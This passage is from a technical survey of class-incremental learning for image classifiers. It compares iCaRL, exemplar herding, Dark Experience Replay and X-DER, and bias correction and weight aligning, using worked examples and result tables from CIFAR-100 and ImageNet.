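$$\|\phi(x) - \mu_y\|^2 = 2 - 2\,\mu_y^\top \phi(x) ,$$

so the nearest mean is also the one with the largest dot product $\mu_y^\top\phi(x)$. The ordinary head computes $w_y^\top\phi(x)$. The two classifiers therefore have the same form, and differ only in where the vector for each class comes from.

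Training fitted the head's stored vector $w_y$ to the features that the extractor produced at an earlier point, but iCaRL can recompute the mean $\mu_y$ after every step by running the exemplars through the current extractor.

Suppose cups have the feature vector (1, 0) and plates (0, 1), and the head's weight vectors are the same. While learning forks, the feature extractor changes so that all features rotate by 90 degrees. Cups now lie at (0, 1) and plates at (−1, 0). If the head's weight vectors don't change, a cup gets a logit of 0 for "cup" and 1 for "plate", and the network calls it a plate. The features still separate the two classes, so the recomputed means, (0, 1) and (−1, 0), classify every image correctly.

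Real training is less extreme, because replay and distillation also adjust the old weight vectors as the features move. Even class means can't separate forks from cups if their features move to the same place, because the two means then coincide.

Classifying by class means also avoids much of the recency bias. Masana and colleagues examined the head of a network trained with iCaRL and found larger weights for the most recent classes, which raise their logits. iCaRL classifies with the means instead of the head, and the means all have the same length. In Rebuffi and colleagues' test with ten classes per step, iCaRL's mistakes were spread almost evenly over early and late classes, while distillation without exemplars predicted recent classes far more often.

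### Switching off one part at a time

Rebuffi and colleagues measured what each part of iCaRL contributes by removing it. They used CIFAR-100, a 32-layer network and 2,000 exemplars. The scores are average incremental accuracies in percent.

| Classes per step | iCaRL | Head instead of class means | No distillation | Exemplars in training only | Distillation without exemplars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
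| 2 | 57.0 | 36.6 | 57.6 | 57.0 | 11.7 |
| 5 | 61.2 | 50.9 | 57.9 | 56.7 | 32.6 |
| 10 | 64.1 | 59.3 | 59.9 | 58.1 | 44.4 |
| 20 | 67.2 | 65.6 | 63.2 | 60.5 | 54.4 |
| 50 | 68.6 | 68.2 | 65.3 | 61.5 | 64.5 |

The variant in the fifth column drops both distillation and class means, which makes it plain replay with sigmoid outputs. With ten classes per step, iCaRL beats it by six points. Class means alone add 1.8 points to plain replay and distillation alone adds 1.2, so using both adds twice the sum of their separate gains.

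Exemplars matter more than either class means or distillation. Distillation without exemplars trails plain replay by almost 14 points with ten classes per step, and by 45 with two. Distillation alone does better only with 50 classes per step, when the network learns CIFAR-100 in two steps.

The results for two classes per step are less favorable to iCaRL. Distillation slightly lowers the score with class means, from 57.6 to 57.0, and plain replay matches the full method at 57.0. Adding distillation to plain replay reduces the head's score to 36.6. Fifty steps of distillation apparently damage the head badly, and the class means help here mainly by undoing that damage.

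Javed and Shafait (2018), in *Revisiting Distillation and Incremental Classifier Learning*, reached a similar conclusion from their own reimplementation. They suspected class means do better because training leaves the head biased, not because the means follow the features. iCaRL distils without a temperature. When they used a temperature of 3 with two classes per step, the head performed as well as the class means. Keeping the temperature at 1 and multiplying the head's outputs by correction factors also closed the gap.

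The value of distillation is also in dispute. *A Comprehensive Study of Class Incremental Learning Algorithms for Visual Tasks* (2020) compared iCaRL with a version that keeps the exemplars and class means but drops distillation. On CIFAR-100 in ten steps, with a memory of 2% of the training images, the right class was among iCaRL's top five predictions 66.5% of the time, compared with 85.1% for the version without distillation. This gap is suspiciously wide, because Rebuffi and colleagues' iCaRL got 64.1% with a single prediction, though with twice the memory. The later implementation probably did not suit this dataset. The smaller differences on faces (96.0% with distillation, 96.4% without) and landmarks (95.1% with, 96.1% without) are more believable, and they also favour leaving distillation out.

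Rebuffi and colleagues also checked how much accuracy iCaRL loses by averaging a few exemplars instead of all the images of a class. They trained the network as usual but classified with the true class means, recomputed from the full training data after each step. Accuracy rose from 64.1% to 64.5% with ten classes per step, and from 57.0% to 59.3% with two.

The small gap also suggests that training on the exemplars over and over did not make their features much different from those of other images in their class. If it had, the true means should have given much higher accuracy.

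### Herding against random choice

Random exemplars might have left an equally small gap, although Rebuffi and colleagues take the gap as evidence that herding finds representative exemplars. The average of $m$ random images typically differs from the class mean by $\sigma/\sqrt{m}$, where $\sigma$ is the spread of the class. With 200 exemplars, the error is about 7% of the spread, and with 20 it is about 22%. Herding therefore can't improve much on random selection until the memory per class gets small. A random list can also be safely cut at any point, since what remains is still a random sample.

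Direct comparisons of herding and random selection mostly find small differences. Masana and colleagues tested both on CIFAR-100 with 2,000 exemplars. Random selection was slightly ahead for plain replay, but herding was ahead for the four other methods, by 3.0 points for BiC (42.9% against 39.9%) and by 1.3 points or less for the rest. They conclude that herding is better for long sequences of steps but not for short ones. Some of these differences may be noise, because they report 36.5% and 37.9% for plain replay with herding in two experiments that appear to use the same setting. That 1.4-point gap is larger than most of the differences between herding and random selection.

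Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2019), who introduced weight aligning in *Maintaining Discrimination and Fairness in Class Incremental Learning*, found only a slight difference between herding and random selection on 100 classes of ImageNet.

However, these experiments don't quite test the reason for using herding in iCaRL. All the methods tested classify with the network's head, so the exemplars affect the result only through training. iCaRL also uses the exemplars to compute the class means it classifies with, so an unrepresentative set harms both training and classification.

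Tests on iCaRL itself have given conflicting results. Javed and Shafait found no significant difference on CIFAR-100 with ten classes per step. They point out that herding picks exemplars whose average matches the class mean in the current features. The features change during the next step, so the two may no longer match.

*A Comprehensive Study of Class Incremental Learning Algorithms for Visual Tasks*, on the other hand, found that random choice lowered iCaRL's top-five accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 66.5% to 64.5% with the 2% memory, and from 47.9% to 43.9% with a 0.5% memory. The $\sigma/\sqrt{m}$ estimate predicts the larger loss with the smaller memory. The study attributes iCaRL's losses to its class means, but they can't be the only cause, because plain replay lost even more with the smaller memory, falling from 70.7% to 63.3%.

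*CARES* (Shanbhag, Moser and colleagues, 2026) also found a small advantage for iCaRL's selection rule on CIFAR-100 in 20 steps, with only 100 exemplars in total and in the easier setting where the learner knows the step. iCaRL's rule reached 60.7%, uniform random selection 59.0%, and random selection with equal numbers per class 59.5%. The equal-per-class result varied by 1.6 points between runs, so iCaRL's lead over it is uncertain. In text classification, *ICARE* (2026) found herding consistently more accurate than random selection.

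Herding does not account for the spread of a class, which may matter more than its small advantage in matching the mean. *Leveraging Complementary Embeddings for Replay Selection in Continual Learning with Small Buffers* compared several selection rules on CIFAR-100, using a replay method that classifies with the head. With 100 exemplars, average incremental accuracy was 40.8% for herding, 41.3% for random choice and 47.0% for MaxHerding. Despite its name, MaxHerding is a coverage rule, which chooses exemplars so that as many images as possible have a similar exemplar. With 2,000 exemplars, its lead over random choice shrank to about two points.

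Herding seems to add a point or two of accuracy in iCaRL, and perhaps more when memory is tight. Selecting exemplars once per class takes little compute. For a method that classifies with its head, there is no strong reason to prefer herding to random choice, and with a small memory a rule based on coverage looks better than both.

### Uniform Herding: choosing again after every step

An obvious response to Javed and Shafait's objection is to repeat the selection whenever the features change. iCaRL can't do this properly because it has discarded the images it would need to choose from. *Uniform Herding* (Subedi, 2026) keeps some of those images.

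The method keeps a pool of candidate images for every class and an active set of $M$ exemplars, which are the only old images it replays. After each step, it gives every class an equal share of the active set, as iCaRL does. It then runs all the candidates through the updated network, computes each class's mean from them, and herds a new active set from scratch. An image dropped from the active set after one step can therefore return after a later one. Each class's pool can hold up to three times the class's share of the active set, so it also shrinks as new classes arrive.

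Subedi tested Uniform Herding on CIFAR-100 in ten steps with $M = 2{,}000$, averaging three training runs with the same order of classes. It reached a final accuracy of 44.0%, against 42.3% for iCaRL, and was ahead in each run. Forgetting, measured here as the average drop from a group's best accuracy to its final accuracy, was 17.2 points, against 24.9 for iCaRL.

The difference in forgetting overstates the benefit of Uniform Herding. Adding each method's losses back to its final accuracy gives its peak accuracy on the classes, about 59.5% for Uniform Herding and 64.7% for iCaRL. Uniform Herding lost less partly because its peak was lower. Its final accuracy was still 1.7 points higher, which is a better measure of how much more it retained.

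Even that margin may not come from reselecting exemplars, because Uniform Herding also uses a different loss and a different type of head from the iCaRL it was compared with. Subedi says the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reselection and proposes an experiment that would, in which the versions differ only in whether they reselect exemplars or just shorten the existing lists.

Uniform Herding also stores up to three times as many images as iCaRL. With $M = 2{,}000$, its pool can hold 6,000 images after each step, including the active ones, or 60 per class instead of 20 by the hundredth class. In Subedi's tests, doubling $M$ to 4,000, which also doubles the pool, raised accuracy by 3.3 points, about twice Uniform Herding's margin over iCaRL. A learner with room for 6,000 images might well do better to replay them all than to keep 4,000 in reserve.

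The tests within Uniform Herding are cleaner, because they change one part at a time:

| Change to Uniform Herding | Final accuracy | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.0% | 17.2 points |
| Random exemplars instead of herding | 41.6% | 18.4 points |
| No distillation | 42.5% | 28.9 points |
| Head instead of class means | 33.5% | 47.6 points |

Herding beat random choice in all three runs, by 1.7 to 2.8 points. Javed and Shafait found a smaller advantage for iCaRL. That would fit with herding working better when the selection is fresh, but the two set-ups differ too much to settle this. The class means made by far the biggest difference, even though Subedi distilled with a temperature of 2. A softer distillation target therefore doesn't always fix the head as it did in Javed and Shafait's experiment.

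Shanbhag and colleagues keep the selection from becoming outdated in another way. Their method also rebuilds the memory after each step from the old exemplars and a temporary pool of new images, but it compares images using a separate network that never changes. On Tiny-ImageNet with 200 exemplars, again with the step known, the method reached 49.5%, against 43.8% for iCaRL's selection rule. On CIFAR-100 with 100 exemplars, the two were within a point of each other. The separate network had been trained on ImageNet, from which Tiny-ImageNet is drawn, which may explain why the method did so much better on that dataset.

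## Dark Experience Replay: storing the network's past answers

Two methods for class-incremental learning share the abbreviation DER. Dynamically Expandable Representation, from *DER* (2021), adds a new feature extractor at every step. Dark Experience Replay, which Buzzega and colleagues introduced in 2020, keeps a single network and stores each exemplar with the logits that the network produced for it at the time. Later training keeps the network's logits for that image close to the stored ones. The name comes from "dark knowledge", Hinton's term for the information in a network's outputs beyond the top class.

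### What logits add to a label

Suppose the memory contains two photographs labelled "cup", one of a wide, shallow cup and the other of a tall one. The network may have given the shallow cup a logit of 5 for "cup" and 3 for "plate", and the tall cup 5 and −1. If these are the only two classes, the probability of "plate" is 12% for the shallow cup and 0.2% for the tall one. Replaying the logits preserves this difference, which the labels don't record.

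Buzzega and colleagues tested whether storing logits makes the memory more informative by training new networks on only its final contents. Networks trained on images with logits performed better than those trained on images with labels, most clearly when the memory was small.

A more direct test comes from Deng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Replay Preserve?*, who scrambled the stored logits. They used a variant of the method that also replays labels, on CIFAR-100 in ten steps with 500 exemplars. For each exemplar, they left the correct class's logit alone and shifted the others by one place among the known classes of each step, so that "plate" might receive the logit for "bowl". The set of values stayed the same, but accuracy fell by 4.7 points on average, and it fell in all 20 runs. The network does seem to benefit from knowing which classes an image resembled. (Scrambled logits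 also teach wrong resemblances. Replacing the values with their average, which teaches none, cost about 3.4 points.)

### The algorithm and its loss

Each update works as in plain replay, except that the loss on the exemplars is the squared distance between their stored and current logits instead of the cross-entropy. The learner crops and flips all the images at random before running them through the network. When reservoir sampling picks a new image for the memory, the learner also stores the logits that the network computed for that image in the same update.

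If $R$ is the batch of exemplars, $z$ the stored logits of an image and $o(x)$ its current ones, the loss is

$$L = L_{\text{new}} + \frac{\alpha}{|R|} \sum_{(x,z)\,\in\,R} \left\| z - o(x) \right\|^2 ,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the second term. The labels of the exemplars don't appear in it at all.

This can go wrong just after new classes arrive. When the first forks appear, the network has only ever learned cups and plates, and may give a fork a high logit for "cup". If the reservoir stores that fork, later training will try to reproduce the mistake. The ++ variant, Dark Experience Replay++, therefore draws a second batch $R'$ from the memory and trains on its true labels:

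$$L_{++} = L + \frac{\beta}{|R'|} \sum_{(x,y)\,\in\,R'} -\log p_y(x) .$$

Buzzega and colleagues report that setting both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to 0.5 works reliably.

The distance term also corrects drift that barely changes the label loss. Suppose the network originally gave a stored image of a cup logits of 10 for "cup" and 0 for "plate", and the "cup" logit has since dropped to 5. The network still gives "cup" a probability of 99.3%, so the derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to that logit is only −0.007. The derivative of the distance term, with $\alpha = 0.5$, is −5. Plain replay, which uses only the label loss, would barely correct the drift until the cup was close to being misclassified.

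Comparing probabilities instead of logits would lose some of this information, because the softmax depends only on the differences between logits. For example, logits of 5 and 3 give the same probabilities as logits of 2 and 0. Buzzega and colleagues chose logits for this reason.

Storing the logits takes little extra memory. A CIFAR-10 image takes 3,072 bytes, and its ten logits take 40 bytes if each is a four-byte number. With 100 classes, the logits take 400 bytes, or 13% of the image's size.

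### Many past teachers and no step boundaries

The algorithm does not depend on when a step starts or ends. Reservoir sampling gives every image the same chance of being stored, and ordinary training already produces the logits. iCaRL does depend on these boundaries, because it must record the old network's outputs before a step and choose exemplars after it.

Buzzega and colleagues built MNIST-360, a test without clear steps. It shows handwritten digits two classes at a time, rotates them gradually, and replaces one of the two digits every so often without telling the learner. With the smallest of three memories, Dark Experience Replay scored 55.2% and plain replay 49.3%. With the largest, they scored 76.0% and 75.2%.

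Distillation in iCaRL uses a single teacher, the network as it stood at the end of the previous step. Dark Experience Replay in effect uses many, because each exemplar's logits are saved at a different moment in training, sometimes when the network is only half trained. Buzzega and colleagues found that this did no harm, perhaps partly because few of the stored logits come from early in a step's training. If the reservoir keeps running while the network passes over a step's data 50 times, only about one in 50 of the exemplars from that step will have logits from the first pass.

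iCaRL replaces its teacher after every step, and each new teacher has already forgotten some of what the previous one had learned. Dark Experience Replay keeps the original logits, so those stored for an image of a cup in the first step are still the target in the fifth. They don't degrade, but they also leave out anything the network learns later.

### Accuracy at three memory sizes

Buzzega and colleagues ran their main experiments on their five-step split of CIFAR-10 and on Tiny ImageNet, split into ten steps of 20 classes with 100 passes over each step's data. GEM (gradient episodic memory) uses its exemplars to rule out weight updates that would raise the loss on old classes, rather than training on them directly. The scores are final accuracies in percent, averaged over ten runs.

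| Dataset | Exemplars | Plain replay | iCaRL | GEM | Dark Experience Replay | ++ variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 200 | 44.8 | 49.0 | 25.5 | 61.9 | 64.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 500 | 57.7 | 47.6 | 26.2 | 70.5 | 72.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5,120 | 82.5 | 55.1 | 25.3 | 83.8 | 85.2 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 200 | 8.5 | 7.5 | – | 11.9 | 11.0 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 500 | 10.0 | 9.4 | – | 17.8 | 19.4 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 5,120 | 27.4 | 14.1 | – | 36.7 | 39.0 |

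Joint training reaches 92.2% on CIFAR-10 and 60.0% on Tiny ImageNet. GEM was too slow to run on the larger dataset.

On CIFAR-10, the ++ variant trails joint training by 27 points with 200 exemplars, 20 with 500 and 7 with 5,120. Plain replay trails by 47, 34 and 10 points. Stored logits therefore help most when exemplars are scarce, and they add less than three points with 5,120 exemplars, or about 500 per class.

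On Tiny ImageNet, the ++ variant's lead over plain replay instead grows with the memory, from 2.5 points to 9.4 and then 11.6, while its gap to joint training falls from 49 points to 41 and then 21. The difference between the datasets probably comes from the number of classes. Two hundred exemplars average about 20 per class on CIFAR-10 but only one on Tiny ImageNet, where a random sample of that size leaves roughly 73 of the 200 classes with none. Logits add information to a stored exemplar but are a poor substitute for a missing one, though Buzzega and colleagues suggest that the method can recover something about a missing class from the logits that class received on images of other classes.

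Almost all of the gain comes from better distinguishing classes learned in different steps. When the network was given the step of each CIFAR-10 image, Dark Experience Replay with 200 exemplars scored 91.4% and plain replay scored 91.2%.

iCaRL's low scores on CIFAR-10 say less about iCaRL in general. Steps of two classes suit its distillation badly, as its own ablations showed, and on CIFAR-100 with 500 exemplars it comes out well ahead. All ten runs also used the same order of classes, so the small variation between them doesn't show how much the results depend on that order.

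### Flat minima and calibration

Buzzega and colleagues looked for reasons the method works beyond its richer targets, and found that it leaves the weights in a flatter region of the loss. When they added random noise to the weights of networks trained on CIFAR-10, the loss rose more slowly after Dark Experience Replay than after plain replay. An estimate of the loss's curvature gave the same ranking. Flatness should help because later training steps will move the weights, and a given move raises the loss less in a flat region.

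That finding is only a correlation, but the same group later tested the idea directly. In *Class-Incremental Continual Learning into the eXtended DER-verse* (2022), Boschini, Bonicelli and colleagues trained networks on nine pairs of successive CIFAR-100 steps. They trained the first step of each pair with an added loss term that favours flat regions, and the second with plain replay. These networks always retained more of the first step than networks trained without the extra term.

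Dark Experience Replay also improves calibration, the match between a network's confidence and its accuracy. A well-calibrated network is right on about 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence. On Tiny ImageNet, the average mismatch was smaller with Dark Experience Replay than with plain replay, which produced more overconfident networks. One would expect this from training on graded targets instead of labels that put all the probability on one class.

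### Scores for classes that did not exist yet

The network in Dark Experience Replay has a weight vector for every class from the start, including classes that arrive later. Each stored set of logits therefore includes a number for every future class, computed before the network had seen any examples of those classes. These numbers can't be used to tell whether an old image resembles a new class, and the method never updates them.

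Boschini and colleagues call this a blind spot and demonstrate it with images of mice. In their order of CIFAR-100 classes, hamsters arrive in the third step, mice in the fifth and shrews in the seventh. A network trained on all classes at once gives mouse images raised scores for both "hamster" and "shrew". With the ++ variant, modified to reduce recency bias, mouse images raised only the "hamster" score of the two. When the class order was reversed, mouse images raised only the "shrew" score.

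Deng and colleagues tried dropping the distance term for all classes learned after an exemplar was stored, and accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 37.6% to 22.5%. When they kept the term but replaced all those stored scores with a constant, −2 or −4, accuracy stayed within a point of the original. The exact values of the outdated logits therefore matter little, but including them in the distance term happens to reduce recency bias, because it stops the newest classes from scoring high on old images.

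Storing the network's past answers only partly protects old classes. Boschini and colleagues found that when DER++ misclassifies an image of an old class, it mostly picks a class from the latest step.

### X-DER: updating the stored logits

Boschini and colleagues' extended version, X-DER, fills in the missing logits as new classes arrive. Whenever the learner replays an old exemplar, it stores the network's current logits for the new step's classes in memory and leaves the stored logits for older classes unchanged.

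Copying the new logits directly would also copy the network's recency bias. X-DER therefore scales them down if they are too high. If $z_y$ is the stored logit of the correct class and $o_{\max}$ the highest current logit among the new classes, the stored value for each new class $k$ becomes

$$z_k \leftarrow o_k \cdot \min\!\left( \gamma\, \frac{z_y}{o_{\max}},\; 1 \right), \qquad \gamma = 0.75 .$$

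Suppose a stored image of a mouse has a logit of 8 for "mouse", and the network now gives it 10 for "shrew" and 5 for another new class. The scaling factor is 0.75 × 8/10 = 0.6, so the memory stores 6 and 3 for the new classes. "Shrew" still has the higher logit of the two, but it is now below the logit for "mouse".

X-DER makes two other changes. For new images, it computes the softmax over only the current step's classes, so that training on these images doesn't push the old logits down. It also adds a penalty if another class's logit gets too close to the correct one. The second change is to train the outputs for future classes in advance, by making them respond similarly to images of the same class.

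The next table gives final accuracies on CIFAR-100 when the classes are learned in ten steps. The results come from Boschini and colleagues, who reran every method in the same code. ER-ACE is a form of replay that computes separate losses for new images and exemplars to limit recency bias.

| Method | 500 exemplars | 2,000 exemplars |
|---|---|---|
| Plain replay | 22.1% | 38.6% |
| ER-ACE | 38.8% | 49.7% |
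| iCaRL | 46.5% | 49.8% |
| Dark Experience Replay | 36.6% | 51.9% |
| ++ variant | 38.3% | 53.6% |
| X-DER without updated logits | 42.7% | 56.6% |
| X-DER | 49.9% | 59.1% |
| Joint training | 70.4% | 70.4% |

iCaRL beats DER++ by eight points with 500 exemplars but loses by almost four with 2,000. Updating the stored logits improves X-DER by 7.3 points with the smaller memory and 2.6 with the larger. The updated logits contain real information, unlike the original ones, since X-DER lost 6.4 points when Deng and colleagues set them all to a single value.

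With this repair, X-DER depends on step boundaries, unlike the original method. It must know which classes belong to the current step, and it refills its memory when a step ends.

### Against newer methods

Dark Experience Replay does much worse when the learner sees each new image only once. Lin, Feng and Lee (2026) compared replay methods in this setting in *DLER*. On CIFAR-100 with 1,000 exemplars, the ++ variant reached 17.2%, slightly below plain replay at 17.6%. Replay with weight aligning, which rescales the head, reached 21.7%, ER-ACE 23.1% and Lin and colleagues' own method 25.1%. On Tiny ImageNet with 4,000 exemplars, the ++ variant was two points behind plain replay. With a single pass, all the stored logits come from a network that has barely learned the class, which may be why replaying them helps so little.

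X-DER's advantage is also less certain in this kind of training. *Reliable Replay through Spatial Coherence in Online Continual Learning* (2026) reports scores of 45.4% for X-DER and 43.7% for DER++ on CIFAR-10 with 500 exemplars, a difference well within the variation between runs. With 20% label noise, both fell to about 28%.

When the network can train on each step many times, stored logits keep more of their advantage. Deng and colleagues compared methods before and after a simple bias correction, which adds the same number to the logits of all classes from the latest step. ER-ACE's lead over plain replay fell from 12.8 points to 0.3, so the correction could supply nearly all of its benefit. Dark Experience Replay still led by 4.8 points and the ++ variant by 5.7. The correction also reduced the penalty for dropping the scores for later classes from 14.9 points to 1.8, but the penalty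 for scrambling the scores for known classes only fell from 4.3 to 4.0.

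## Bias correction and weight aligning: repairing the last layer

Adding a single offset to the newest classes' logits, as Deng and colleagues did, is one of several methods that repair only the classifier head and leave the feature extractor unchanged. The case for these methods rests largely on an experiment in *Large Scale Incremental Learning* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2019). They trained a 32-layer network on CIFAR-100 in five steps of 20 classes, using 2,000 exemplars and distillation, and reached a final accuracy of 40.3%. When they froze the feature extractor and retrained only the head on all the training images, including those that a real learner would have discarded, accuracy rose to 60.9%.

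The features therefore still separated the old classes much better than the head did. But Zhao and colleagues reached 70.1% accuracy by jointly training a 32-layer network, so roughly nine points of the lost accuracy probably come from the features, and changing the head cannot recover them.

Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025), in *Heads collapse, features stay*, measured the same gap at many memory sizes by comparing the network's own accuracy with that of a linear probe, a new head trained on the frozen features. A small memory kept the old classes separable in the features, but the network's own head needed a far larger one, and the gap closed only when the memory held nearly all the old data. They attribute this to long training, which packs the features of a class's stored images tightly around one point. Many boundaries then separate the stored images perfectly, but most of them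 fit the rest of the class badly.

### Measuring the recency bias

Zhao and colleagues counted the errors behind the low accuracy. They trained a network on CIFAR-100 in five steps with 2,000 exemplars, then tested the final network on 8,000 images of old classes and 2,000 of the newest 20 classes.

| Training | Old-class images assigned to a new class | Old-class images assigned to the wrong old class | New-class images misclassified |
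|---|---|---|---|
| Exemplars alone | 4,027 | 1,333 | 314 |
| Exemplars and distillation | 4,314 | 1,012 | 383 |

The network assigned about half of the old-class images to a new class. Together with the new-class images it classified correctly, these made up at least 57% of the test images, although the newest 20 classes accounted for only 20% of the test set.

The bias also appears when the learner sees each new image only once. In *Online Continual Learning via Logit Adjusted Softmax*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained networks this way on CIFAR-100 in ten steps. Plain replay assigned about 38% of the test images to the newest ten classes, where an unbiased network would assign about 10%.

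### Why distillation does not remove it

Distillation cut confusions among old classes by about a quarter, as its designers intended. But the network also misclassified 287 more old-class images as new classes. Overall, it misclassified 34 fewer old-class images and 69 more new-class images, so its accuracy fell slightly.

The cause is the distillation loss, which computes its softmax over the old classes only. Suppose the earlier network gave an image of a cup a logit of 4 for "cup" and 2 for "plate". At a temperature of 1, these become probabilities of 88% and 12%. If the new network gives the image the same two logits and a 7 for "fork", the old-class probabilities are still 88% and 12%. The distillation loss is at its minimum, even though the network now classifies the cup as a fork. If the network had instead swapped the logits for "cup" and "plate", the loss would have risen from 0.37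 to 1.89.

Confusing an old class with another old class therefore incurs a large penalty, while confusing it with a new class can incur none. Only the cross-entropy term compares old logits with new ones, and in the last of the five steps it has 25 exemplars of each old class and 500 images of each new class.

Zhao and colleagues add that the problem can build up over several steps. The biased network becomes the teacher for the next step, where its newest classes count as old ones. Distillation then preserves the teacher's tendency to favour those classes over still older ones.

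iCaRL largely avoids the bias by classifying with class means instead of the head. Wu and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues keep the head and correct its scores.

### BiC: a scale and an offset

Wu and colleagues' method, BiC (short for "bias correction"), leaves the old-class logits as they are and changes the new-class logits with two numbers, a scale $\alpha$ and an offset $\beta$:

$$q_k = \begin{cases} o_k & \text{if } k \text{ is an old class} \\ \alpha\, o_k + \beta & \text{if } k \text{ is a new class.} \end{cases}$$

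Each step has two stages:

1. BiC sets aside a tenth of the exemplars, along with an equal number of images per new class. It trains the whole network on the remaining data, using cross-entropy and distillation.
2. It freezes the network and chooses the $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that minimise the cross-entropy of the corrected logits on the images it set aside.

The second stage needs images that the network has not trained on. By the end of training, the network classifies most of its training exemplars correctly, so the bias hardly shows on them.

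In the last CIFAR-100 step, a tenth of the memory is only two or three images per old class. That is enough to fit the correction because all the new classes share the same two parameters. The correction raised final accuracy from 40.3% to 56.7%, about four fifths of the gain from retraining the head on all the data.

Holding out exemplars lowers accuracy because it leaves fewer for training the features. When Wu and colleagues held out a fifth of the exemplars instead of a tenth, accuracy fell to 54.3%, and with two fifths it fell to 51.2%. If the trend also holds for smaller shares, holding out even the first tenth lowers accuracy by one or two percentage points.

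Holding out exemplars is a greater drawback when memory is scarce. Wu and colleagues also trained a network to recognise 10,000 people's faces in ten steps, with 50,000 exemplars. By the last step the memory held about five images per person, one of which BiC had to hold out. It still recognised 88.0% of the test images at the end, compared with 65.6% for iCaRL.

### Weight aligning: a correction without held-out images

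Zhao and colleagues found that they could estimate the correction from the weights themselves. A logit is the product of the length of the class's weight vector, the length of the feature vector, and the cosine of the angle between the two:

$$o_k = \|w_k\|\,\|\phi(x)\|\cos\theta_k .$$

A class with a longer weight vector therefore tends to get larger logits, whatever the image shows. After the first step, the network had learned 20 classes from equal numbers of images, and their weight vectors had roughly the same length. After every later step, the new classes had much longer weight vectors than the old ones.

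Zhao and colleagues attribute the bias to the unequal numbers of images per class. Each training image pulls its own class's weight vector towards the image's features and pushes the other classes' vectors away. With 500 images per new class and 25 per old class, the new vectors are pulled far more often.

Weight aligning shortens the new vectors once, after each step's training. It computes the average length of the old classes' weight vectors and of the new classes' weight vectors, and multiplies every new vector by the ratio:

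$$\gamma = \frac{\text{mean of } \|w_k\| \text{ over old classes}}{\text{mean of } \|w_k\| \text{ over new classes}}, \qquad w_k \leftarrow \gamma\, w_k \ \text{ for each new class } k .$$

Suppose the old vectors have an average length of 1.0 and the new ones 1.6. Then $\gamma = 1/1.6 = 0.625$. For an image of a cup, the network gives "fork" a logit of 6.4 and "cup" a logit of 5.0, so it answers "fork". After aligning, the logit for "fork" is 0.625 × 6.4 = 4.0, so the network answers "cup". An image of a fork with logits of 9.6 for "fork" and 5.0 for "cup" is still classified correctly, because 9.6 shrinks to 6.0, which is still above 5.0.

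The method has no parameters to fit or tune, so the network can train on every exemplar. It shrinks all the new classes' vectors by the same factor, so their relative lengths stay the same. Zhao and colleagues also tried scaling every class's vector to length one after training, but this worked less well.

With distillation in both cases, forcing equal lengths during training gave a final accuracy of 46.0%, while aligning afterwards gave 59.2%. Zhao and colleagues suspect that if the head can't adapt freely to the new data, the features change more to compensate. A bias in the features is harder to undo because all the classes share them.

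The length of a weight vector is only a rough guide to the size of its logits. In most image networks, the feature extractor ends by setting negative values to zero, so features are never negative. A large negative weight then makes the vector longer but the logit smaller. For instance, the vector (3, −4) has length 5 but gives the features (1, 1) a logit of −1. Scaling the vector down also raises a negative logit instead of lowering it, since multiplying −1 by 0.625 gives −0.625. Zhao and colleagues therefore tried setting negative weights in the head to zero after each update, which improved accuracy on 100 classes of ImageNet.

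### Why aligning and distillation work better together

Zhao and colleagues tested weight aligning and distillation separately and together in the five-step CIFAR-100 experiment. Scores are percent accuracy over all classes learned so far.

| Training | 40 classes | 60 classes | 80 classes | 100 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exemplars alone | 70.7 | 58.2 | 49.2 | 43.3 |
| With distillation | 72.8 | 60.1 | 49.9 | 42.9 |
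| With aligning | 74.3 | 64.0 | 56.9 | 50.8 |
| With both | 75.5 | 68.7 | 63.1 | 59.2 |
| Joint training | – | – | – | 70.1 |

After the last step, weight aligning alone adds 7.5 points and distillation alone subtracts 0.4. Together they add 15.9, more than twice the sum of their separate effects.

In the cup example, suppose that without distillation the network has partly forgotten the difference between cups and plates, and gives the cup 5.0 for "plate", 4.5 for "cup" and 6.4 for "fork". Aligning reduces "fork" to 4.0, but the network then wrongly answers "plate". With distillation alone, "cup" scores higher than "plate", but "fork" scores higher than both, so the network still answers "fork". It gets the image right only if distillation ranks the old classes correctly and aligning lowers the new class's score below that of "cup".

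The error counts are consistent with this account. When the network assigned an old-class image to some old class, it chose the right one 66% of the time without distillation and 73% with it. Before aligning, the network assigned fewer than half of the old-class images to old classes, so distillation's advantage applied only to those. Aligning extends it to more images by moving them back to the old classes.

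The extra benefit appears only from the third step onwards, however, and then grows. With 40 classes, the combination adds 4.8 points, slightly less than the sum of the separate gains, 3.6 and 2.1. One reason may be that the bias is milder at first, when the memory still holds 100 exemplars per old class. The pattern also fits Zhao and colleagues' point about biased teachers, because a teacher's bias can do harm only if the teacher has already been through an incremental step.

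This result may help explain why adding distillation to replay lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100 in experiments by Masana and colleagues. They did not correct for recency bias in those tests, so the new classes' high scores may have hidden much of distillation's benefit.

### From 100 classes to 1,000

The largest differences between these methods appear on full ImageNet. The table gives top-five accuracies in percent after the last of ten equal steps. All the incremental methods had the same number of exemplars. EEIL (end-to-end incremental learning), a 2018 method, counters the bias by fine-tuning the network on equal numbers of images per class.

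| Method | ImageNet, 100 classes, 2,000 exemplars | ImageNet, 1,000 classes, 20,000 exemplars |
|---|---|---|
| iCaRL | 63.8 | 44.0 |
| EEIL | 80.2 | 52.3 |
| BiC | 84.4 | 73.2 |
| Weight aligning | 84.1 | 81.1 |
| Joint training | 95.1 | 89.1 |

With 1,000 classes, weight aligning comes within eight points of joint training in top-five accuracy, while iCaRL falls 45 points short of it. Top-five accuracy is a lenient measure, however. When only the highest-scoring class counts, weight aligning's final accuracy is 55.6% and iCaRL's is 22.7%.

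EEIL and iCaRL fall much further behind on the larger benchmark. Wu and colleagues attribute this to similar classes. ImageNet contains many breeds of dog, and with 1,000 classes, near-identical ones are more likely to arrive in different steps. Even a small bias then makes the model mistake many images of the older breed for the newer one. A difference in imbalance can't explain the results, because both benchmarks end with 20 exemplars per class.

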